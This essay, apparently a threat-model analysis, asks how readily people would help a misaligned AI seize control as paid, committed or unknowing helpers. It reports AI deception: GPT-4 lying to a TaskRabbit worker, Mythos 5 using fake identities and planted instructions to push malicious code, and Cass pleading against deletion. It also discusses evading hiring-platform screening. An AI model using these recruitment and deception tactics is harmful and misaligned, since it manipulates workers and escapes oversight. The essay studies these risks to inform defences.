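People who set fires for money can't easily tell themselves that nobody will get hurt, as laptop hosts could. In March 2024 a group of young British men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a low-level drug dealer, planned the attack for the Russian paramilitary group Wagner, whose members he had met on the messaging app Telegram. Earl recruited Jake Reeves without ever meeting him, according to Citizen Digital's *Six jailed in UK over arson ordered by Russia's Wagner Group*.

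The fire caused £1 million of damage. Earl's fee was £9,000, but his handlers reduced it because he hadn't waited for their final confirmation, according to The Moscow Times (2026). A judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody and a further six on licence, and Reeves to 13 years.

Earl knew whom he was working for, and money may not have been his only motive. The judge noted that Earl already belonged to several pro-Russian propaganda channels, CFJC Today reports. Some of the others seem to have been easy to exploit. Their lawyers said Russian operatives had preyed on their clients' money, drug and mental health problems.

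Money seems to have been enough for Roman Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian living in London. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports that he had advertised for work in a Telegram job chat. A Russian-speaking handler who called himself "El Money" recruited him and an accomplice, and in 2025 they attacked two London properties and a car linked to Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. Nobody was hurt. In June 2026 a judge sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years in prison and his accomplice to two, and told Lavrynovych that he was "easily bought". According to Newsday, the judge also said that Lavrynovych's low intellectual functioning made him vulnerable.

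The Moscow Times reports that the court never established who El Money was, although the BBC later linked the name to a Russian diplomat. For an AI, this anonymity matters more than the price, because police can arrest the people it hires without learning who paid them. A German security official made a similar point in OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, calling such recruits "cheap, fast and safe", presumably meaning safe for the handler.

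Sabotage that needed careful recruitment and planning during the Cold War now takes a few hours on Telegram and some cash, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The Associated Press, in reports carried by Newsday, counted no cases of arson or serious sabotage linked to Russia in 2022, two in 2023 and 12 in 2024. Its wider count, which includes cyberattacks and attempted assassinations, had reached at least 192 across Europe by the time of the Starmer case.

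These numbers are tiny compared with the population of Europe, even though a government was behind the campaign. They might be large compared with the number of attacks the handlers wanted or the number of people they asked, but nobody knows those figures. The quality of the recruits is easier to judge, since Earl couldn't follow a simple instruction to wait and the Starmer fires did limited damage. An AI that hires whoever answers an advertisement for easy money should expect similar helpers, and a plan that depends on exact timing or discretion would suffer.

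### Does it matter that the employer is a machine?

Few people seem to object to working for a machine when the job is harmless. Hundreds of thousands have signed up to RentAHuman, a site that advertises AI employers. If the instructions were harmful, people might still refuse a machine even if they would work for a human stranger.

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2024), Lanz, Briker and Gerpott compared how people responded to unethical instructions from a human supervisor and from an AI one. Across four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, people were consistently less willing to obey the AI, including in an experiment where real money was at stake. This seems to be partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. The effect reduces p for an AI that gives orders openly, but not to zero, since some participants did what the AI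 told them.

Advice seems to work differently from orders. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib and colleagues gave people advice before a task in which they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people lie more, and AI-written advice had about the same effect as human-written advice, whether or not participants were told who wrote it. Perhaps people who stand to gain from lying want an excuse and don't much care whether it comes from a person or an AI.

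An AI might also persuade people that a harmful act is right. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested how far such influence shifts moral judgements. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups and asked them to answer 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. Another answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same reply. The other two heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI but was actually recorded. The voice gave one group only an answer and gave the other a sentence or two of reasons as well. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors' and the voice's answers contradicted what most people think is right.

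The researchers measured conformity on an index in which a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The AI that gave no reasons had much less influence than either the AI that did (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations) or the actors (0.83). The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons (0.22) was not statistically significant, but with only about 41 people per group, this doesn't prove that the two were equally persuasive.

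Participants also wrote their answers down. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI give reasons. People apparently went along with the actors to avoid standing out, whereas the AI's reasons may have changed some people's minds. A real change of mind would be more useful than agreement under pressure to an AI that needs someone to act alone, later and out of its sight. The study can't show that such a change would last or lead to action, because the dilemmas were imaginary and participants didn't have to act on them.

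An AI can pose as a person to avoid the resistance that Lanz and colleagues found. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 postings on RentAHuman were labelled "human", including every one that came through a programmatic channel. Lavrynovych took orders from someone he knew only by a name on a screen, and Reeves never met the man who recruited him, so neither would have noticed much difference if an AI had written the messages.

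### What money buys, and what screening could change

People are easiest to hire for small jobs that look harmless, and the employer's main difficulty is choosing among applicants. Paying to use someone's name or address is also cheap, even when that person knows something is wrong and has to keep up the pretence for years. Some people will commit arson for less than £10,000, but the risk is a greater drawback than the price, because most of them have problems that make them unreliable.

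None of these employers paid for an insider's access. The closest case is Travis, who was on active duty in the US Army while he hosted laptops, but he sold his name and address, not his access as a soldier. Some insiders sell their access, and a high enough price may raise the chance that a given person agrees. But if an employer needs one particular administrator and that person refuses, the employer can't turn to the next applicant and has revealed an interest in the system to someone who can report it.

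Money also loses its appeal when the helper knows that the AI intends to take permanent control. A payment is worth something only if the helper expects to survive and the money to still be accepted. The helper would have to trust the AI to keep its promises afterwards, when nobody could force it to. Paid help is therefore likely to come from people who don't know about the plan, don't believe it or don't think that far ahead.

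Job platforms could make such people harder to reach by screening postings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to their 303 postings. Four rules flag suspicious wording, such as requests to create accounts, share login details, get past login codes or keep the work secret. The other three flag postings that move contact or payment off the site, offer many places at a low price, or pay people to follow social media accounts. The rules flagged 52 postings, of which 51 were abusive by the researchers' own labels. The one mistake came from the rule about many cheap places.

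The rules are unlikely to do this well elsewhere, because the researchers wrote them after reading the same postings they tested them on. They point out that an employer could also evade the rules by rewording a request or splitting a large job into smaller ones. YeckehZaare's study used hand-written keyword rules for a different purpose, to find out what proof employers wanted from workers. Those rules caught only 10.4% of the listings that human readers identified as asking for proof of identity.

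A harder problem is that a posting can be harmless in itself, such as a request to ask a library about its opening hours, so nobody would block it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters therefore have to consider combinations of tasks that look harmless one at a time. A platform is well placed to do this because it sees every job an account posts, while each worker sees only one. An AI could spread its jobs over many accounts and several sites, which would make the pattern harder to find but would also require it to set up and maintain more accounts.

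Checking employers' identities would make it harder for an AI to hire people. At present, identity checks fall mostly on workers. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of the tasks required workers to prove who they were, while the labels describing employers come from the employers themselves or from the platform, and nobody has verified them. If every employer had to prove that an identifiable person was behind the account, an AI would need to find a human to front for it before it could hire anyone else. The laptop cases show that such people exist and don't charge much, but each one is another person who could talk or whom investigators could trace.

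Screening also works only where a platform can do it. The overseas IT workers found Chapman on LinkedIn, and Russian handlers look for recruits in Telegram job chats. Even if RentAHuman blocked every suspicious posting, an AI could still privately message people looking for work, as these recruiters did.

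## People who would help out of conviction

A paid helper who learns that the AI intends to take permanent control has good reason to stop, but a helper who wants that outcome does not. The AI could tell a committed helper more of its plan and rely on them for longer, which would make them more useful than a courier or a laptop host.

Three convictions could lead someone to knowingly help a misaligned AI. The first is successionism, the belief that AI ought to take humanity's place. The second is that humanity ought to end, whatever comes after it. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) reports that some scholars see extinction as a possible solution to the Earth's problems, because it would reduce the evil and suffering that humans cause. The third is that a particular AI would rule better than present governments. Someone who believes this may care a great deal about people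 and want them to survive.

Some committed helpers support the AI's plan, and others are loyal to the AI itself. Suppose an AI tries to seize the world's nuclear weapons to force everyone to make paper clips. One officer helps because he thinks a single owner of all nuclear weapons would bring world peace. Another doesn't care about peace or paper clips and helps because the AI asked him to. The first officer might change his mind if he saw that the plan would lead to war, but the second might not.

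Emotional attachment can produce this second kind of loyalty, for example in someone who has confided in the same chatbot since childhood. Religion might produce it too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a 2015 attempt to found a church called Way of the Future, devoted to worshipping "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

### Successionism in its holders' words

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the intelligent machines that would succeed us as the children of our minds. He thought we could be proud of them as our descendants, even as they outgrew us.

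Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), makes a similar case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for four reasons that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed today's humans.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
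3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four points but pointed out that they leave open what kind of succession we get. He said that someone in Russia before the revolution might have agreed that the country needed change but still wanted to know what kind before supporting it. Sutton thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. He also said that whether we see AIs as our offspring or as strangers feels to him like a choice.

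Someone who accepts Sutton's argument has little reason to take risks for an AI, since succession would happen without their help. Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which would rule out a takeover.

Sutton's views could still lead people to help an AI more openly. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* calls for avoiding "centralized control based on fear/safety". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued in another talk that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. Someone who agrees might campaign against restrictions on AI or argue against shutting down a suspicious system. Both are legal and could help a misaligned AI more than running a secret errand for it would.

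Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, is more concerned with what the successor should be like. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining a "worthy successor" as one that is more capable and intelligent than all of humanity, better able to survive and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the subject in New York. He told one speaker who disagreed with the audience that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would oppose the speaker's view.

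The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, also thinks successionism is uncommon, even in San Francisco, though she has overheard people say that humans could disappear if something better replaced them. She quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk used the same metaphor in October 2026, when he described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader".

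### De Garis's forecast of a war

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on building artificial brains, predicted that such beliefs would split humanity over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them, almost as a religious duty, despite the risk that the artilects would wipe out humanity. "Terrans" would try to stop the Cosmists, by force if necessary. De Garis thought the war could come late this century and kill billions of people.

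In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) mentions the prediction of a global war over "species dominance" and suggests counting such a war as another risk of AI progress. He also lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among objections to worrying about AI.

If de Garis were right, a large faction could defend an AI's data centres and supply some of the tens of millions of workers it would need in case C, after an open break with humanity. But his forecast is speculation about how people would react to a technology that did not exist when he wrote, so we can't use it to estimate how many Cosmists there would be. Cosmists also want to build artilects in general, so they might not side with the first AI that tried to seize power, especially if they thought a better one was on its way.

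### Utilitarians in AI companies

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a more respectable moral theory, total utilitarianism, could lead to the same conclusion. The theory holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting every sentient being impartially. If AIs are sentient, their wellbeing counts too. They might also get far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, and there could be far more of them. Total utilitarianism would then recommend giving them the resources, even if that left nothing for humans.

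The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries". According to the essay, they describe a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. The essay treats this as a sign of utilitarian priorities, since a utilitarian who had to choose between humans and the AIs would probably choose the AIs.

The essay's main worry is that some utilitarian employees of AI companies might be tempted to release an AI capable of taking control. This could happen if voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything and these employees thought the decision would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of wellbeing. They wouldn't have to want humanity to die out, and the essay accepts that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction. It considers the utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists,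 who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use instead of wellbeing, because the utilitarians' views sound kinder.

The evidence about particular people is thin. The essay lists two marriages, a shared house and links to the effective altruism movement. These show that people know each other, but not what any of them would do if human survival conflicted with AI wellbeing.

Effective altruists who discussed the essay made the stronger objection that a utilitarian has good reasons to want humans to stay in control. AIs might have no wellbeing, or might mostly suffer, and nobody can be confident that they would create a flourishing future. Even someone who wanted a universe full of happy AIs would first have to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's happiness. Some also pointed out that their movement worries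 almost obsessively about human extinction.

This reply works well against the idea that utilitarians would knowingly help a misaligned AI. It is less reassuring about the essay's scenario, in which the employees release an AI because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it shares their values.

### AI as a better ruler

The third conviction seems to have more supporters than the first two, at least among people who work on AI. Many of them call the idea "handover", meaning that humanity survives but lets a benevolent AI decide its future. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for humanity once we were satisfied that it was fully aligned. An essay published by the research organisation Forethought argues that we should aim for the right kind of handoff to AI and worry mainly about the wrong kind.

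Some supporters compare AI with human rulers. *Suicidal Compassion* cites Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But Davidson was comparing AI with a single person who controlled the world, not with a democracy.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) attributes to Teslo an estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is at best an informed impression, because Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, and many of her examples come from conversations there. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied in late November 2026 that he or his company supports handover, but Williams does not believe him.

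Supporting handover is also very different from helping an AI take power on its own initiative. Someone who wants a careful transfer to a tested system might see an AI's scheming as proof that it had failed the test.

### What polls can tell us

Pollsters have mostly asked people about living under powerful AI rather than being replaced by it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults. In the poll, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% had a negative view of an AI-run future, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. The remaining respondents to each question can't all be counted as supporters of AI rule, because some were unsure. On another question, about a world without work, 65% were opposed, 20% were in favour and 15% didn't know.

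An earlier poll by Blue Rose Research (2026) asked whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people". Only 17% chose beneficial. ITIF, a Washington think tank, accused the firm in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of presenting its results selectively and of showing people a political advertisement with a baseless claim about job losses. If the firm's methods push people towards negative answers, more people may welcome powerful AI than its polls suggest. However, the broad finding doesn't depend on one firm. In a separate survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, but people still preferred humans to make consequential decisions.

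Expecting AI to destroy humanity is also different from wanting it to. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants in a 2023 American survey agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". But 72.4% also called the safety of AI one of the most important issues in the world, so most participants were presumably worried.

The best-known numbers for successionism itself are one person's estimates, not poll results, and nobody knows how far off they are. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. *Suicidal Compassion* uses these numbers to argue that utilitarian views are the more common.

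Even in a proper poll, careless answers and jokes could outnumber the sincere answers of successionists, because successionism is so rare. When the Pew Research Center asked volunteers in a 2022 online poll whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. The true share of Americans with such a licence is close to zero.

Even a much smaller error would spoil an estimate of successionism. Suppose one adult in 1,000 sincerely wants AI to replace humanity, but 3% of respondents tick boxes at random or for fun, and half of those tick "yes". The poll would show about 1.6% in favour, sixteen times the true figure. Asking more people wouldn't help, because the same share would answer carelessly. A better poll would identify careless respondents by including questions with only one sensible answer, and would ask about replacement in several ways to see whether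 people were consistent.

Estimates of how many people hold such views could also be too low, particularly inside AI companies. Michael Druggan posted accelerationist opinions on X while working at xAI, and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked at the company because of his posts about AI philosophy. Colleagues who agreed with him may have learnt to keep quiet, including in surveys.

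### From opinion to action

Even an accurate poll would measure what people think, but the willing share, p, depends on what they do when asked. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko have studied the gap between opinion and action in political violence, and in 2017 they proposed picturing radicalisation as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid runs from people with no interest in a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for it is justified, up to a few who feel a personal duty to act. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, up to terrorists.

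McCauley and Moskalenko keep the pyramids separate because a person can be high on one and low on the other. About 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. Many people who do act don't have radical opinions, and may join in for a friend, for excitement or to escape their problems. Teslo cites a poll in which 17% of American voters supported the killing of a health insurance executive, but hardly any of them have tried to kill one.

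Attitudes to AI show a similar gap. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, people tended to agree with basic protections for AIs but disagreed with stronger statements. For example, they tended to disagree that they would consider joining a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs, which is far easier than helping an AI escape.

If one adult in 1,000 were a sincere successionist and one in 100 of those would act on that belief, only one adult in 100,000 would help. But the 1% rate comes from research on political violence, and it could be too low for an AI that asks for something smaller, because renting a server or keeping a secret takes less courage than planting a bomb. The rate could also be too low because most people with radical opinions never receive a personal request, whereas an AI could ask each of them directly, start with a harmless favour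 and encourage them for months.

The rate could also be too high. Extremist groups give their members friends, status and the example of others who have already acted, as Aum Shinrikyo did for its inner circle. An AI that has to keep its helpers apart for secrecy can offer less of this, though it could provide some company itself.

People who would help an AI out of conviction can also change their minds. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) writes that he used to believe humans were merely a stepping stone for AI and no longer does, although he still finds the arguments compelling. A takeover that needed his help for two years might have lost it before the two years were up.

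### Would a misaligned AI be the successor they want?

Most successionists want an AI to replace us only if it is better than we are, and a misaligned AI might have goals they would find worthless. A successionist who hopes for a universe full of joy, art and discovery has no more reason than anyone else to help an AI that would fill it with paper clips.

Other supporters set conditions too. *Martin Rees*, an interview with the astronomer published by Faggella, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Émile Torres (2026), a critic of all these views, points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who want "posthumans" to replace our species reject AI successionism. These people want to become the posthumans themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers, so an AI that intended to discard them would be of no use to them.

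A person who wants humanity to end seems easier to satisfy, but may also have conditions for helping. Someone who wants people gone for the sake of wildlife would not welcome an AI that covered the planet with data centres. Someone who wants to end suffering would need to know that the AI would not create more of it.

A few beliefs fit a misaligned AI much better. Some accelerationists think that greater intelligence ought to win, so in their view an AI could prove itself worthy just by winning. Faggella's definition may allow a similar reading, since the word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability.

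Some people might also help a misaligned AI because of a utilitarian argument. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives a first-pass argument that utilitarians shouldn't care much about alignment research. If AIs are conscious or have preferences that matter morally, a total utilitarian need not mind much that they don't share human preferences, as long as the AIs' preferences are satisfied. A commenter replied that the post missed the key considerations, and that preventing unaligned AIs from controlling resources makes sense even on a utilitarian view that cares about the very long run. Anyone who accepted the original argument could help a misaligned AI without being mistaken about its goals, but would still have to believe that it was conscious or had preferences that mattered morally.

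People loyal to the AI itself don't need it to have good goals. But their loyalty may depend on the personality they know, and they might feel betrayed if they learned that the AI had made up that personality for them.

To win over most other sympathisers, a misaligned AI would have to lie. Some of the lies would be hard to check. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so an AI could tell Rees's readers that it was conscious with little risk that they would prove it wrong. It could also promise to upload its helpers after the takeover. These people would still be helping knowingly, but they would be wrong about what the AI wanted.

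A believer who discovers such lies may know where the servers are and who else is involved, whereas a suspicious courier can report only a strange parcel. Believers who care what the successor is like will also keep asking about it, which gives them more chances to notice inconsistencies in the answers.

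## People who would help without knowing it

Unknowing help is the hardest kind for refusal to block, because people can't refuse to help a misaligned AI if they don't recognise that they are being asked to. Someone who is firmly against AI taking over will still collect a parcel for a company that pays on time if they don't know that the company belongs to a misaligned AI. For a request that looks innocent, the willing share, p, is therefore the share of people who would do an ordinary job or favour, whatever they think of AI.

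Unknowing helpers can be wrong about different things, which affects what might make them refuse. Some don't know the purpose of the task. A worker on RentAHuman who phones a library to ask its opening hours doesn't know why the employer wants them, and still wouldn't know if the employer admitted to being an AI.

Others understand the task but think a person set it. A rule that AIs must identify themselves could lead some of them to refuse, since Lanz and colleagues found that people are less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI than from a person.

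A helper may also wrongly believe that a task is authorised or does some good. A technician who resets a password because head office seems to have asked for it knows what he is doing, but is mistaken about who wants it done and why. He could discover the mistake by phoning head office. This kind of mistake matters most for people in trusted positions, because much of their work is doing sensitive things when the right person asks.

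### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face in an airport terminal in Kuala Lumpur. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, went on trial for murder and faced the death penalty. Ng reported for the Associated Press that their defence was that they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show.

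The judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled in August 2018, after the prosecution had finished presenting its evidence. He found signs of a "well-planned conspiracy" and was not persuaded by the prank defence, according to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018). Malaysiakini reported that he accepted the prosecution's case that the women, together with four people still at large, had intended to kill Kim, but that he thought there was too little evidence to call the killing a political assassination.

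Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) explains that the judge had found a prima facie case. This meant the evidence was strong enough that the women had to answer it, but it was not a verdict. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah. The next month Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, causing hurt by dangerous means, and she was free by May. No court gave a final ruling on whether the women knew what they were doing.

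If the women were telling the truth, deception can lead people to carry out a killing themselves, a far more serious act than forwarding a parcel. A prank is unusually good cover because people expect strange instructions and an upset target, so what would normally be warning signs already have an explanation. If the judge's provisional view was right, the women helped knowingly and were more like the arsonists whom Russian handlers hired over Telegram.

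Even if the women's account is true, their part took only moments and required no special skill or access. A false story that convinces someone for that long might not keep convincing them through months of work.

### The worker who asked about robots

The best-known case of an AI misleading a hired worker comes from a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, asked half-jokingly whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle.

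GPT-4 had a lot of help, though people often retell this as if it had thought up the scheme and carried it out alone. The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher did the clicking and typing. The experimenters had also steered it towards TaskRabbit and prompted it to reason aloud about what to do next. The lie seems to have been the model's own idea, because its reasoning included a note that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse.

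The worker had asked the right question, since the puzzle was meant to keep robots out. But he couldn't check the answer, and the job was too small to argue over. This was one exchange, so we can't infer from it how many workers would have accepted the excuse.

AI agents can now act without a researcher at the keyboard. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which the mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators gave an agent called Cass an email account, social media and a payment card. When they asked it to report a pothole, Cass also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. Later they told Cass that they would delete it unless its online shop sold a mug by 9 a.m. This time it told at least one stranger, a newspaper's technology editor, that it was an AI about to be switched off. It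 didn't sell any mugs, so admitting this didn't help, though perhaps nobody wanted a mug anyway.

### An attempt to deceive a software maintainer

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, an AI agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer was in a position to help the agent because maintainers decide which changes go into a project.

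AISI had been testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

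In the worst case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through an open-source project unrelated to the test. Anyone can propose a change to such a project. The agent used an invented name to propose a change containing malicious code, then praised the change under a second invented name. SecurityBrief UK reports that after a further rejection, the agent said the malicious code had been an accident, made superficial changes and tried again. It also began emailing people directly. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agent had harmed anyone.

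A stranger helped the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, who posted a warning that the code was malicious. The agent's two identities argued with him so confidently that he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. Demir had come across the attempt by chance, and he told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that he thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

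Refusal worked here even though the AI had researched its targets, invented supporters and kept changing its story. The maintainer and Demir didn't need to know they were dealing with an AI, because the code alone gave them enough reason to refuse.

But the outcome depended heavily on who happened to be paying attention. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that it depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer might have caught the code without Demir, but we can't be sure. Demir could step in only because the project discusses its changes in public, and a passing student wouldn't see a message that an AI sent privately to an administrator.

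The agent had also limited itself to one developer's work because it thought that was the way to its target, so the maintainer's refusal was a serious obstacle. An AI that could use any of a thousand projects would need only one of them to work and could move on to a less careful maintainer, though each attempt would also risk running into someone like Demir.

### How much the test conditions explain

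AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, so the public can't use the models in this form. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, or specifically told them not to. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

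Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, takes the incident more seriously because agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods that nobody authorised. Their disagreement is mainly about the AI, and it matters less to the question of human refusal because the maintainer faced the same lies whatever caused them.

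It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

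Later models don't show a clear trend. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident with its newer models, they began the same attack far less often. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

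The agent also hid instructions where it expected the developer's AI coding assistant to read and follow them. Fry's experiment suggests how this might work with an assistant that has access to someone's accounts. Her team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with a man called George, who was really Fry using another phone number. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it, and Cass gave him its passwords. An AI that can persuade a person's software in this way can get help without giving the person a chance to refuse.

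### Innocent agents in law

Criminal law has long dealt with people who take part in a crime without knowing it. In a sixteenth-century English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although his wife had handed over the apple. She was an *innocent agent*, meaning a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who lacks the guilty state of mind it requires. The law treats the person who used the agent as the one who committed the crime.

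When innocent people are used to carry out a crime, responsibility normally passes to the person who planned it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that this principle breaks down when the planner is an AI. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The workers may not know that the scheme is illegal, the user didn't intend a crime, and the developer didn't foresee one. The AI planned the scheme, but the law doesn't treat an AI as a person or as capable of having a guilty mind, so responsibility may fall on nobody.

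Krook examines five scenarios, including one with an anonymous user and one in which AI agents recruit further agents. For each, he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, only one is a clear yes, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Five of those nine are for the AI itself, which can't be liable in any of the scenarios, so the tally overstates the gap in liability. But the gap is real in the pyramid scheme scenario, and it would be just as real if a misaligned AI sent unknowing helpers on errands.

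The workers can sometimes be prosecuted. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance. When the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, so the police have a strong incentive to pursue the worker. Similarly, after Kim Jong-nam's death, the two women stood trial while four other suspects remained at large.

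Krook proposes new duties for everyone involved except the AI. Workers would have to take reasonable care when an AI agent hires them, for example by checking before they accept a huge transfer of money. Workers and users would both face *strict liability* for risks that have become common knowledge, meaning they could be held liable even if they were careful and meant no harm. For users, he borrows from a British law that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for what it does. Knowingly bypassing an AI's safety restrictions would also be an offence. Courts could judge developers by their companies' systems and practices, without having to find one guilty employee, and hold them strictly liable for large-scale harm to society.

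He rejects punishing AIs themselves. A user could open a new chat and repeat the crime, and an AI could copy itself elsewhere.

These reforms would not deter an AI that was trying to take control, and if it succeeded there might be no courts left to try anyone. They could help only by changing what people do beforehand. Stricter rules for developers and users should reduce the number of unsupervised agents with access to money and accounts, which would give AIs fewer chances to start recruiting people. The rules would do little about an AI that had already escaped its developer's control.

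The duty of care for workers applies most directly to unknowing help. Workers would ask more often who was hiring them and why if they could get into trouble for not asking. Some would turn down jobs that they now accept, and an AI would need better cover stories. But a reasonably careful worker would still find nothing wrong with a request for a library's opening hours.

Strict liability for workers could backfire by lowering r, the effective report rate. A worker who realises halfway through a job that something is wrong may be the best source of a report, but will hesitate to go to the police if that means confessing to an offence. A rule that protected workers who came forward promptly would reduce the problem.

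### How long ignorance can last

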